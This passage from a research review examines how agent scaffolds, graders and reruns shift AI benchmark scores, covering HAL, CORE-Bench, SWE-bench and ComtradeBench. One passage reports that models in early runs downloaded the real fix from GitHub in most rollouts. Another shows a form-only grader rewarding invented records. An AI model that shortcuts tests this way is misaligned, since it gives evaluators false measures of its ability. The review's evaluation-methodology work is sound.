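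### Faults that a score hides

Some scaffold effects are bugs. HAL's team used GPT-5 to search 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks for problems, and checked samples of the model's findings by hand. In 40% to 56% of failed tasks, depending on the benchmark, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing software package. On AssistantBench, a web research benchmark, such obstacles occurred in 56% of failures but only 2% of successes. A more reliable scaffold might have let some of these runs succeed, although an agent that got past the obstacle could still have failed later.

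Agents also received conflicting instructions on AssistantBench. The benchmark's instructions were to return a blank answer if the agent couldn't find the information, while the scaffold's were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models then explained why they had no answer, and the grader counted the explanation as a wrong answer.

Other faults raise scores. For the airline tasks in τ-bench, HAL's team used the benchmark's official few-shot scaffold, which shows the model worked examples. Those examples included tasks from the test itself, which an ordinary leaderboard entry would not have revealed. The team discovered the problem after spending about $1,000 on the runs and threw out every result from that scaffold.

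In the transcripts, agents that took steps to verify their answers were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This doesn't show that checking caused the success, or that added checkers explain gains, since an agent with a nearly finished solution has more to check than one that is stuck.

### The CORE-Bench case

In each of CORE-Bench Hard's 45 tasks, the agent gets the code and data from a published paper and has to install the software, run it and answer questions about the results. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42.2% for $169 with the CORE-Agent scaffold. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, and it scored 77.8% for $87. HAL's team checked his results and corrected some grading errors, which raised the score to 95.5%. The team described this in a December 2025 post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with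 Claude Code)*.

With the original grading, changing the scaffold raised the number of tasks Opus 4.5 solved from 19 to 35 and cut its cost per success from $8.89 to $2.49. The cost figures are less reliable than the scores. HAL ignores discounts for cached input, which may help one scaffold more than the other. Costs also vary between runs. One DeepSeek R1 agent cost about $35 in one of its two runs on this benchmark and $128 in the other. The halving of Opus 4.5's total cost rests on one run in each scaffold, so it may be partly luck.

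The grading errors came from the benchmark's rule for numerical answers, which accepted any value within a 95% prediction interval computed from three runs of each paper's code. When all three runs gave the same number, the interval shrank to a single point, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. Some questions were also ambiguous. The best agents scored about 20% when the benchmark was new, so few got far enough to expose these problems.

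HAL's team marked Opus 4.5's answers on eight tasks as correct and removed one task because its data was no longer online. That left two failures among 44 tasks. (Adding eight to 35 gives 43 successes, not 42, so either the removed task or one of the eight had probably counted as a success already.)

HAL lists a corrected score only for the Claude Code run, but the same corrections might have helped the CORE-Agent run too. We therefore can't simply credit the scaffold with 36 points of the total gain and the grading with 18. If the corrections added none of the eight tasks, CORE-Agent would score 19 out of 44, or 43%. If they added all eight, it would score 61%. With correct grading, the scaffold's effect could be anywhere from about 34 to 52 points. That is large either way, but comparing 42% with 95% overstates what is known about it.

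Other Claude models gained less from Claude Code, and one did worse:

| Model | In CORE-Agent | In Claude Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42.2%, $169 | 77.8%, $87 | +35.6 points |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4%, $92 | 62.2%, $68 | +17.8 points |
| Sonnet 4 | 33.3%, $100 | 46.7%, $66 | +13.3 points |
| Opus 4.1 | 51.1%, $412 | 42.2%, $332 | −8.9 points |

Opus 4.1 ranks first of the four in CORE-Agent and last in Claude Code. But each cell is a single run on 45 tasks, so a difference between two cells has a margin of error of roughly 20 points. Only Opus 4.5's gain is clearly larger than that. The CORE-Agent runs for the two Sonnet models also used a high reasoning setting, while the Claude Code entries don't list one.

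To explain this result, HAL's team guessed that Anthropic may have tuned the 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones. Nobody has tested either explanation. The team had designed HAL assuming that any model could be used in any scaffold without much trouble. After this result, they began looking for scaffolds that suit particular models.

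### Scaffold effects on coding benchmarks

Epoch AI reports smaller differences on SWE-bench Verified, where changing the scaffold shifted scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch considers the scaffold the most important choice in setting up such a benchmark. For comparison, it tried different prompts and randomness settings on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions that needs no scaffold. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain.

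Epoch also thinks scaffolds matter most for weaker models. In the CORE-Bench case, however, the newest model gained the most. Both could be true if scaffolds can help in different ways, such as making up for a weak model's mistakes or giving a strong model more freedom.

Scores from different organizations are harder to interpret. For SWE-bench Pro, Future AGI, a company that sells evaluation tools, compares a standardized run of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.89%, with three coding agents that the company Augment Code ran on the same model. Separate teams ran these tests, so the environments and limits may have differed as well as the scaffolds. The company that hosts a model can also matter. HAL's team noticed that one provider had replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name.

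Token use can vary far more between scaffolds than success rate does. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev found up to a fortyfold difference in tokens per solved task, while success rates for the same model differed by no more than eight points.

### How much of a ranking belongs to the model

These cases show that a scaffold can change a ranking, but not how often. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimates this from 30,859 rollouts on 22 benchmarks, nine from HAL and 13 from a collection called Harbor Index. It uses generalizability theory to split the variation in scores into parts and estimate which parts would persist under different test conditions.

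The analysis starts from single outcomes, in which a model in a scaffold either solves a task or doesn't. For each HAL benchmark, the researchers fit an equation for the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance of solving the task:

log-odds = average + task + model + scaffold + task–model + task–scaffold + model–scaffold

The task term is low for hard tasks, and the model and scaffold terms are high for good models and scaffolds. The paired terms capture effects specific to a combination. For example, a model that does unusually well in one scaffold has a high model–scaffold term there. The researchers estimate the variance of each term, which measures how widely its values spread. This type of equation also has a residual variance for the chance in a single yes-or-no result, fixed at π²/3, or about 3.29.

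Suppose an evaluator wants to rank models, and tests all of them on the same t tasks in the same s scaffolds. The reliability of the ranking is

R = V_M / (V_M + V_MT/t + V_MS/s + V_E/(t·s))

V_M is the variance between models, V_MT the task–model variance, V_MS the model–scaffold variance and V_E the residual. R is 1 if the scores reflect only lasting differences between models, and 0 if they reflect none. R has no separate task or scaffold terms because a hard task or a poor scaffold affects every model equally, so it doesn't change their order.

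Take V_M = 1, V_MS = 0.5, V_MT = 1 and V_E = 3.29. With 50 tasks and one scaffold,

R = 1 / (1 + 0.02 + 0.5 + 0.066) = 0.63

Adding tasks shrinks the 0.02 and 0.066 terms but not the 0.5, so with one scaffold R cannot exceed 1/1.5 = 0.67. Running the original 50 tasks in three scaffolds takes 150 rollouts per model, reduces the 0.5 to 0.167, and raises R to 0.83. Using the same 150 rollouts for 150 tasks in one scaffold would give an R of only 0.65.

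If the goal is to rank whole systems, each a model in a particular scaffold, then V_MS is no longer an error, because the model and scaffold come as a package. The formula becomes

R_system = (V_M + V_S + V_MS) / (V_M + V_S + V_MS + (V_MT + V_ST + V_E)/t)

where V_S is the scaffold variance and V_ST the task–scaffold variance. If V_S is 0.5 and V_ST is 1, then 50 tasks give a reliability of 0.95. The same data can therefore rank systems very well and models only moderately well.

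HAL's benchmarks show this contrast clearly:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Reliability for systems | Reliability for models | For models, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
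| USACO | 307 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Online Mind2Web has more than six times as many tasks as CORE-Bench Hard but ranks models much less reliably. On every benchmark, adding unlimited tasks would raise that reliability by less than 0.10. The published values fit the formula with a single scaffold. If that is the formula used, Online Mind2Web's reliability ceiling of 0.153 means that its model–scaffold variance is about five and a half times its model variance.

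The researchers also estimate how closely the model rankings from two randomly chosen scaffolds would agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement ranges from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. These estimates are rough. For example, the 95% interval for Online Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

CORE-Bench Hard has the best agreement between scaffolds, even though Claude Code reversed the order of several Claude models there. The agreement estimate covers 34 models, counting each reasoning setting separately, and their scores range from about 4% to 78%. Across such a wide range, scaffolds can agree on which models are strong and which are weak while disagreeing about the few at the top. The estimate is therefore less useful to a buyer choosing between two leading models.

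### Are scaffolds more important than models?

Gundlach and colleagues conclude from HAL's data that scaffolds explain more of the variation in performance than models do. They first predict scores from cost and benchmark alone, then find that adding the scaffold improves the prediction more than adding the model does.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* analyzes all nine HAL benchmarks together and finds about a 50% chance that models vary more than scaffolds. This doesn't quite conflict with Gundlach and colleagues' result, because they compare systems at equal cost. Better models often cost more, so controlling for cost may remove some of the difference between models. Most scaffolds also appear on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to tell a good scaffold from one that suits its benchmark.

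The joint analysis gives stronger evidence about single tasks, with an 84% chance that success on particular tasks depends more on the scaffold than on the model. Two scaffolds can have similar overall scores but solve different tasks.

### Ranking agents for less money

Adding tasks to a benchmark soon stops helping, so an evaluator can save money by running fewer tasks per benchmark across more benchmarks. With the same total number of tasks, the projected reliability of a general model ranking rises from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine. Running about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144, while the full set costs more than $47,000.

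To check their adjusted model ranking, the researchers compared it with results on four benchmarks they had left out of the calculation. It matched those results better than a ranking by average score did. Each comparison had only 6 to 20 models, too few to be confident of the improvement on any single benchmark.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) also cuts costs, by keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. This removes 44% to 70% of the tasks and still ranks new agents well, even if they use a scaffold that none of the earlier agents used. Predictions of their actual scores are much less accurate. The ranking result is consistent with the high reliability for systems in the table, because it concerns whole agents. It doesn't show that a ranking of models would stay the same with a different scaffold.

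### What leaderboard data leave open

People chose which scaffolds to run with which models on HAL, rather than assigning them at random. Benchmark creators often write a scaffold for their own benchmark, and outsiders submit the combinations that interest them. HAL's team also skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000. If the missing combinations would have produced different results from those that were run, the estimates are biased. A factorial design, such as running three models in each of three scaffolds, avoids this problem.

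Each HAL benchmark in the reliability analysis has only two or three scaffolds, and many models ran in just one of them. USACO, a set of programming contest problems, has 13 models but 14 model–scaffold pairs, so only one model ran in both scaffolds, and the figures provide almost no evidence about how scaffolds affect different models. The τ-bench figures have another weakness, because the dataset includes the few-shot scaffold that HAL's team had rejected for leaking test examples.

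Teams also put unequal effort into different systems. CORE-Agent uses prompts written for reproducing papers, while HAL's generalist has to use the same prompts everywhere. Carlini's Claude Code entries cover four Claude models, and HAL lists no Claude Code runs with other companies' models. HAL also ran OpenAI's models through an older API. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI says the newer one improves results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3%. A low score can therefore mean that a model is weak, that it doesn't suit the scaffold, or that nobody spent much time getting the two to work together.

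Finally, switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code changes every part of the scaffold at once, so HAL's data can show that Opus 4.5 did far better with one than the other, but not which part made the difference.

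## Experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model

Several groups ran controlled comparisons of scaffolds in 2026, with seemingly contradictory results. The scaffold mattered far more than the model in some comparisons and barely changed the score in others.

### Three models in three scaffolds

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, chosen to match the full benchmark's mix of difficulty. They wrote three scaffolds for the purpose:

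- The minimal scaffold keeps the whole history in the context, describes every tool at length and passes on raw error messages. It doesn't retry failed tool calls.
- The improved scaffold summarizes older steps and retrieves the five most relevant ones. It offers fewer tools, gives clearer error messages and retries failed calls.
- The full scaffold adds a self-check after each step, looks for repeated actions and can go back to an earlier checkpoint.

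Each rollout could take up to 50 steps. The success rates below are averages over two runs, in percent, and the variances are in squared percentage points.

| Scaffold | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | Variance across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 1.72 |
| Improved | 56.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 1.17 |
| Full | 65.5 | 63.5 | 60.5 | 4.22 |
| Variance across scaffolds | 29.56 | 12.17 | 13.72 | |

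GLM-5.1 averages 58.17, so its three scores are 5.67 below, 1.67 below and 7.33 above its average. The mean of the squares is (32.1 + 2.8 + 53.8)/3 = 29.56. The other variances work the same way. The bottom row averages 18.48 and the right-hand column averages 2.37, which gives

18.48 / 2.37 = 7.80

Squaring makes the difference between scaffolds and models look larger than it is in the scores. In percentage points, the typical spread is √18.48 = 4.3 across scaffolds and √2.37 = 1.5 across models, so scaffolds moved scores a little under three times as much as models did. Moving from the minimal to the full scaffold added 8.5 to 13 points for every model, while models in the same scaffold never differed by more than 5 points.

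### What the ratio depends on

Zhang and colleagues chose the three models because their scores on a coding leaderboard were close (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6). That's a fair choice for their thesis, which covers only models of similar strength, but it keeps the model variance, the denominator of the ratio, small. If we replaced Kimi K2.6 with a model that scored 15 points lower in every scaffold, the scaffold variances would stay the same and the ratio would drop from 7.8 to 0.3.

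The minimal scaffold also raises the ratio because it is deliberately bare. Without that scaffold, the same formula gives 3.3. In the logs, models using the minimal scaffold often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps or lost track of something in the long history.

Even the full scaffold may have limited the models' performance. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran almost all of SWE-bench Verified in three widely used scaffolds. Their weakest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, solved roughly 63% to 68% of the tasks, depending on the scaffold. GPT-5.4 reached only 63.5% in the best of Zhang and colleagues' scaffolds. The two groups used different samples of tasks, but the 50-step limit and the cap of 4,096 tokens on each reply may have kept GPT-5.4 from solving some tasks.

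The ratio also depends on how we treat the interaction between model and scaffold, which is included in both the numerator and the denominator of the 7.8 figure. If we first average each scaffold's scores over the models, and each model's scores over the scaffolds, the variances are 16.67 for scaffolds and 0.56 for models, with another 1.81 for the interaction, and the ratio is about 30. A ratio that changes this much with the definition isn't much use as a general estimate, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that 7.8 is universal.

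They also count ranking reversals. With three pairs of models and three pairs of scaffolds, there are nine chances for two models to swap places, and they did so six times. But three of the six depend on half-point gaps:

- GPT-5.4 leads Kimi K2.6 by 3 points in the minimal scaffold, trails it by half a point in the improved one and leads by 3 again in the full one. That counts as two reversals.
- GLM-5.1 leads Kimi K2.6 by half a point in the minimal scaffold and trails by 2.5 in the improved one.

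Each score comes from 200 rollouts, so half a point is one rollout. One more success or failure could have tied these pairs.

### A preregistered comparison on GAIA

Starace (2026) published his predictions and analysis plan for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* before collecting any data. He ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from the two easier levels of the GAIA benchmark, with three attempts at each question.

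The simplest scaffold is ReAct, a loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. In the planner–actor–rater scaffold, one role plans, another carries out the plan and a third decides whether the answer is good enough. In the planner–executor scaffold, the model writes a plan without using any tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt. The same model plays every role.

The results for Level 2, the harder of the two levels, are below. Where a cell has two numbers, the first counts crashed attempts as failures and the second leaves them out.

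| Model | ReAct | Planner–actor–rater | Planner–executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 / 56.0 | 69.8 / 84.9 | 65.5 / 82.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 62.0 / 75.5 | 59.7 / 72.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 / 31.5 | 42.6 / 52.9 | 22.5 / 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

The study reports that changing the scaffold moved Opus 4.7's accuracy by as much as 28 points. This headline figure excludes attempts that crashed because of a particular error in Anthropic's web tool. Counting those attempts as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The crashes were probably not random, because they happened after the software had removed earlier web addresses from the history. That is more likely on long attempts, which are often the hard ones. The true gap may therefore be between 14 and 28 points.

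Starace's four predictions did unevenly:

- At least one model would show a gap of 10 points or more on Level 1. This held, with a gap of 23 points for Haiku.
- Stronger models would have smaller gaps. Starace rejects this because Opus had the largest gap on Level 2.
- The planner–actor–rater scaffold would beat ReAct on Level 2 but not on Level 1. On Level 2, this held for the Claude models but not clearly for Gemini or GPT-5.5.
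- The planner–executor scaffold would help most on questions with attached documents. This failed. Only one of ten combinations of model and level supported it, and that one depended on the crashed attempts. Only 16 questions had such attachments.

The rejected prediction about stronger models should be reconsidered because the scaffolds didn't all have the same tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the two planning scaffolds had web search and a text editor. A gap between ReAct and either of the others could therefore come from the tools, the loop, or both. Starace points out that only the two planning scaffolds can be compared without this problem.

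In that comparison, the weakest model, Haiku, is by far the most sensitive to the choice of scaffold. On completed Level 2 attempts, the two planning scaffolds differ by 27 points for Haiku, 11 for Gemini, 4 for GPT-5.5, 3 for Sonnet and 2 for Opus. On Level 1, they differ by 25 points for Haiku and no more than 3 for any other model. So the data fit the original prediction fairly well when the tools are the same, although much of the evidence comes from one model doing badly with one scaffold.

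Each gap is the best of three scores minus the worst, so three identical scaffolds would still produce a positive gap by chance. Chance could explain part of GPT-5.5's gaps of 4 and 6 points. The evidence for model–scaffold interaction is much stronger. A regression that let the scaffold's effect vary by model fit the data far better than one that didn't (χ² = 83 with 8 degrees of freedom, p < 0.0001).

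Starace planned to use the models' reasoning modes but ran everything without them to save money. A separate planning step might help less when a model already plans while reasoning, so the gaps may not hold in normal use.

The scaffolds also differed in tool use and cost. On Level 2, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 9 for planner–actor–rater and 6 for planner–executor. Gemini with planner–executor was the most accurate combination and the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer. Sonnet with planner–actor–rater cost $1.20 per correct answer and was much less accurate.

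### Six scaffolds and eight models

*Harness-Bench* (2026) uses a larger factorial design, with six complete scaffolds and eight models. It labels each task by what it demands of the scaffold, such as coordinating tools, tracking state or recovering from errors. With these labels, readers can check whether a scaffold's advantage with a given model holds across different demands or reverses.

Liu and Han report that scores in Harness-Bench ranged over 23.8 points across six scaffolds run with the same set of models. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) summarizes another Harness-Bench result, that weaker models were more sensitive to the scaffold. Its own experiments cross four scaffolds with five models on three benchmarks.

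Harness-Bench ran each combination of task, model and scaffold only once, so luck could easily produce a gap or a reversal for any single pairing of model and scaffold. This affects a scaffold's average over eight models less. Like HAL, Harness-Bench also swaps whole scaffolds, so it can't show which part helped.

A large spread in scores may even come from the adapter that connects a scaffold to the benchmark. Liu and Han describe a different comparison of five scaffolds, in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete adapter.

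### Where the scaffold hardly moved the score

In February 2026, METR tested whether its own scaffolds were making models look weak. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes half the time. It compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in METR's ReAct scaffold, and GPT-5 in OpenAI's coding scaffold Codex and in METR's Triframe. Triframe is more elaborate than the ReAct scaffold. At each step, it generates several possible actions, has the model rate them and carries out only the highest-rated one.

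Claude Code and Codex didn't do noticeably better than ReAct and Triframe, even though both are commercial products that their makers have tuned for their own models. METR resampled its results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe may be slightly better, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

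METR also checked whether its token budget had limited Claude Code's performance. Raising the limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the preliminary result. The transcripts suggest another explanation, because GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its work by offering to do more for a user who wasn't there. That behavior makes sense for a product that people normally use interactively. METR thinks better prompting could moderately improve both products. Its test also can't rule out a modest difference between the scaffolds, since a nonsignificant result doesn't show that they are equal.

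In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight models in three public coding scaffolds (mini-swe-agent, Pi and OpenCode) on all 642 tasks of a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. Pi and OpenCode have tools for reading, searching and editing files, which mini-swe-agent lacks. Each cell shows the success rate and, where the paper's text gives it, the number of tokens used per solved task.

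| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6%, 3.5–3.7M | 96.6%, 3.5–3.7M | 96.4%, 3.5–3.7M |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5%, 2.6M | 96.0%, 1.3M | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The scaffold made little difference to the success rates of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per success in mini-swe-agent as in Pi. For Inkling, Pi was clearly worse than the other two scaffolds.

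Applying Zhang and colleagues' formula to these success rates gives an average variance of 3.7 across scaffolds and 16.8 across models, for a ratio of 0.22. The ratio in their own experiment was 7.8. The choice of models again explains part of the difference, because Inkling scores well below the other two models. With only GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, the ratio would be 0.8.

Dan and colleagues also split the variance in individual outcomes. The task accounted for 31.7%, the model for 2.65%, the scaffold for 0.29% and model–scaffold interaction for 0.36%. The remaining 65% came from differences specific to a task in a particular run. Because each combination of model and scaffold had only one counted attempt per task, they couldn't separate luck from a scaffold's lasting strengths on certain tasks.

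### How much a rerun moves the score

Running the same system again also changes the score, and most scaffold comparisons don't measure by how much. Liu and Han tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, then repeated many of the runs with nothing changed so they could compare the differences between scaffolds with the differences between reruns.

They divided SWE-bench Verified into the 45 tasks that human annotators had rated hardest and a larger set of 447. These are some of the results on the hard tasks, with reruns separated by commas:

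| Scaffold | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | GLM-5.3-Flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 11, 10 | 22, 19 | 24, 23 | 36, 37, 36 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 15, 13 | 20, 18 | 21, 20 | 37 |
| OpenCode | 11, 11 | 18, 18 | 27, 27 | 38 |

GLM-5.3-Flash solved 22 tasks in Claude Code on its first run and 19 on a second run with the same setup. Someone who saw only the first run might have concluded that Claude Code was the best scaffold for the model.

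Liu and Han call a task a flip if it succeeds in one run and fails in the other. Switching scaffolds flipped a median of 13% of the hard tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. The tasks that only one scaffold solved in the first round were not the ones it alone solved in the next. There was little sign that these three scaffolds are good at different tasks, although HAL's data had suggested that scaffolds differ in this way.

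On the larger set, two scaffolds running the same model differed by no more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons, even allowing for uncertainty. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Of the three scaffolds, these two send the model the most and the least text at each step.

There were exceptions. OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, and reruns gave consistent results. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode trailed both other scaffolds by 8 to 9 points. Many of that model's replies hit the output limit, and OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue when this happens. For some models, the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but for another it cost three to four times as much.

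The flip rate gives a quick way to judge other experiments. If a fraction f of tasks flips between runs and neither system is better, the standard error of the difference between two scores on n tasks is about

√(f/n)

At a flip rate of 13%, the standard error of the difference between two scaffolds is 5.4 points for 45 tasks and 1.7 points for 445. A difference has to be about twice its standard error to be convincing. Liu and Han similarly estimate that a 45-task comparison would detect a gap of a dozen points only about half the time.

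With 100 tasks and two runs per cell, the standard error in Zhang and colleagues' experiment would be about 2.5 points. The gains from moving from the minimal to the full scaffold, 8.5 to 13 points, are well beyond that. The ranking reversals are not, because each requires one model to lead in one scaffold and trail in another, and the smaller of these two gaps is 2.5 points or less in all six cases.

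But a 13% flip rate may be too high for that experiment. The two runs differed by at most one point in each of its nine cells, whereas a 13% flip rate would typically produce differences of about three. It isn't clear why the runs agree so closely. If the scores are that stable, some of the reversals may be real, at least on those 100 tasks.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* shows how noisy a small comparison can be. In its 15-task test on τ-bench, the largest scaffold effect was 0.267, or four tasks. GPT-4o had an average reward of 0.667 when it called tools directly and 0.400 in a ReAct scaffold. When the researchers reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with direct tool calls, without changing anything, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of 0.133, or two tasks.

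So luck alone can produce half of the largest effect, and none of the three models had a statistically significant gap between its best and worst scaffolds. The ReAct scaffold came last for all three, but this is only weak evidence of a real effect, because the same scaffold would come last for all three about one time in 16 if the four were equally good.

### Why the experiments disagree

The best explanation seems to be that the experiments compare different kinds of scaffolds. Liu and Han, and Dan and colleagues, used popular coding scaffolds that their developers maintain and test. Zhang and colleagues included one they deliberately made bare. Competent scaffolds may produce similar results, while a poor one can make a model perform much worse.

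On CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 36 points higher in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, but on different tasks it did no better in Claude Code than in METR's ReAct scaffold. The difference in tasks means this isn't a clean test, but it suggests that the CORE-Bench result may reflect a weakness in CORE-Agent more than a special strength in Claude Code.

Results for ReAct are also mixed. METR's version performed about as well as Claude Code, while Starace's version ranked last with Opus 4.7. Both use the same simple loop, so the loop alone probably doesn't explain the poor result. Starace's version had different tools from the scaffolds it was compared with, which may explain a good part of the gap.

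Weaker models also seem to need more help from the scaffold. Wang and Huang (2026) report the most extreme results in *Mingbird*, which describes a scaffold they built for small models that run on a personal computer. The smallest model they tested scored 0.821 in their scaffold and 0.271 in the best of three others. In those other scaffolds, most of its runs stopped within two minutes, although the time limit was at least 90 minutes.

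Wang and Huang measured their own scaffold, Mingbird, on their own tasks, so the size of its advantage needs an independent check. They also tested its completion checks separately. When a model reports that it has finished, Mingbird checks the working directory and rejects the report if the checks fail. Turning off five of the six checks lowered the average score by 0.152 (95% interval 0.064 to 0.246) on 18 tasks that hadn't been used in the design. A strong model is more likely to do such checks without being forced to.

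Haiku's results on GAIA, Inkling's on SWE-bench Pro and those reported from Harness-Bench also suggest that the scaffold matters more for weaker models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is an exception, since it had the largest scaffold gap on the hard tasks but was far from the weakest of the models Liu and Han tested. Opus 4.5's large gain on CORE-Bench Hard is another exception.

An easy benchmark also limits how much a scaffold can help, since a model that solves 96% of tasks can't gain more than four points. On the 51 hardest tasks in Dan and colleagues' benchmark, Inkling solved 21 with Pi and 32 with OpenCode, a gap of 22 points compared with 7.5 on the full set. But limited room for improvement can't explain all of the small effects. GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 of the same 51 tasks in every scaffold, and Liu and Han found that no scaffold was consistently better on their hard tasks, where most models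 solved half or fewer.

Internet access could also create a gap between scaffolds, because one with good web tools could score higher by making the answer easier to find. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of rollouts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked all network access except the connection to the model, as Dan and colleagues did.

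### When the scaffold does the model's work

A scaffold can do so much of a task that the score no longer depends on the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* examines such a case in ComtradeBench, a benchmark that some of the paper's authors had built earlier.

An agent in ComtradeBench has to download trade records from a simulated online service, which splits them across several pages. The service sometimes returns an error, repeats a record or mixes summary rows in with the data. The benchmark was supposed to test whether the agent retries after errors, removes duplicates and summary rows, and submits the complete set.

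But the original scaffold made all of them automatically. The model did little more than fill in the query and choose when to stop. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 points out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

A separate fault was that the grader checked only the form of a submission. It compared the number of rows with the number the agent had reported, for example, but never compared the records with the true ones. A set of invented records received 0.987 out of 1, the same score as the correct set. An empty file with a tidy report received 0.648.

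The paper writes a score as S(m, c, j), where m is the model, c the scaffold and j the grader. D_claimed is the set of decisions that the benchmark is meant to measure, and D_model is the set that the scaffold leaves to the model. The score can be read as a measure of the model's ability only if

D_claimed ⊆ D_model

and the grader gives better work a higher score. ComtradeBench failed both conditions.

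The model's choices also have to vary, and at least two of them have to lead to different average results. A halfway scaffold left the model only one decision, whether to retry or skip a page after an error. In 120 episodes, no model ever skipped a page, so the scores did not measure how well models make that decision.

If a benchmark fails the condition, its designers can let the model make the decisions that the scaffold was making, or they can keep the scaffold and present the score as a result for the whole system. The original scaffold is a good product for a company that only wants clean trade data, and it's useful to know that a cheap model or no model would be enough.

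To repair ComtradeBench, the researchers wrote a slim scaffold that left every decision to the model, and a new grader that compared the submission with the true records and scored it by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. They then ran a 2×2 experiment that paired the old and new scaffolds with the old and new graders, using seven models on one task with five random variations.

In the original scaffold, every model scored 0.987 with the original grader and 1.000 with the new one. The slim scaffold gave these scores:

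| Model | Slim scaffold, original grader | Slim scaffold, new grader |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.781 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.523 | 0.000 |

Changing only the grader left all seven models tied, because the scaffold still completed the task perfectly for every model. Changing only the scaffold separated the models, but the scores were inaccurate. Llama received 0.523 for entirely wrong submissions, while GPT-5 received 0.768 for perfect ones. With both changes, the scores ranged from 0 to 1 and matched the quality of the work.

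Four models still tied at 1.000 on this task. A larger test, with eight models, five tasks and ten variations of each task, separated the models better. Average F1 ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama and the small model Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had similar averages, 0.930 and 0.924, but GPT-5's worst run scored zero, while Haiku's worst scored 0.787.

The weakest models may have scored zero because the slim scaffold gave them extra work, rather than because they made bad decisions. It requires a model to write out every cleaned record in its submission, at about 54 tokens each. With the halfway scaffold, which handled the files, Llama retrieved about 83% of the records. With the slim one, it submitted nothing usable. On a task with 750 records, the standard output limit of 6,000 tokens would let a model submit only about 15% of them, however good its decisions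 were. The researchers left that task out of the main results.

The grading fault seems to be uncommon. The researchers ran the graders of four agent benchmarks and read the code of five others. Of the nine, only ComtradeBench graded purely on form, and six mainly checked the outcome, such as the final answer or the state of a database. The grader for τ-bench, one of those six, correctly rejected both a corrupted database entry and a wrong answer.

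## Experiments that change how agents are connected

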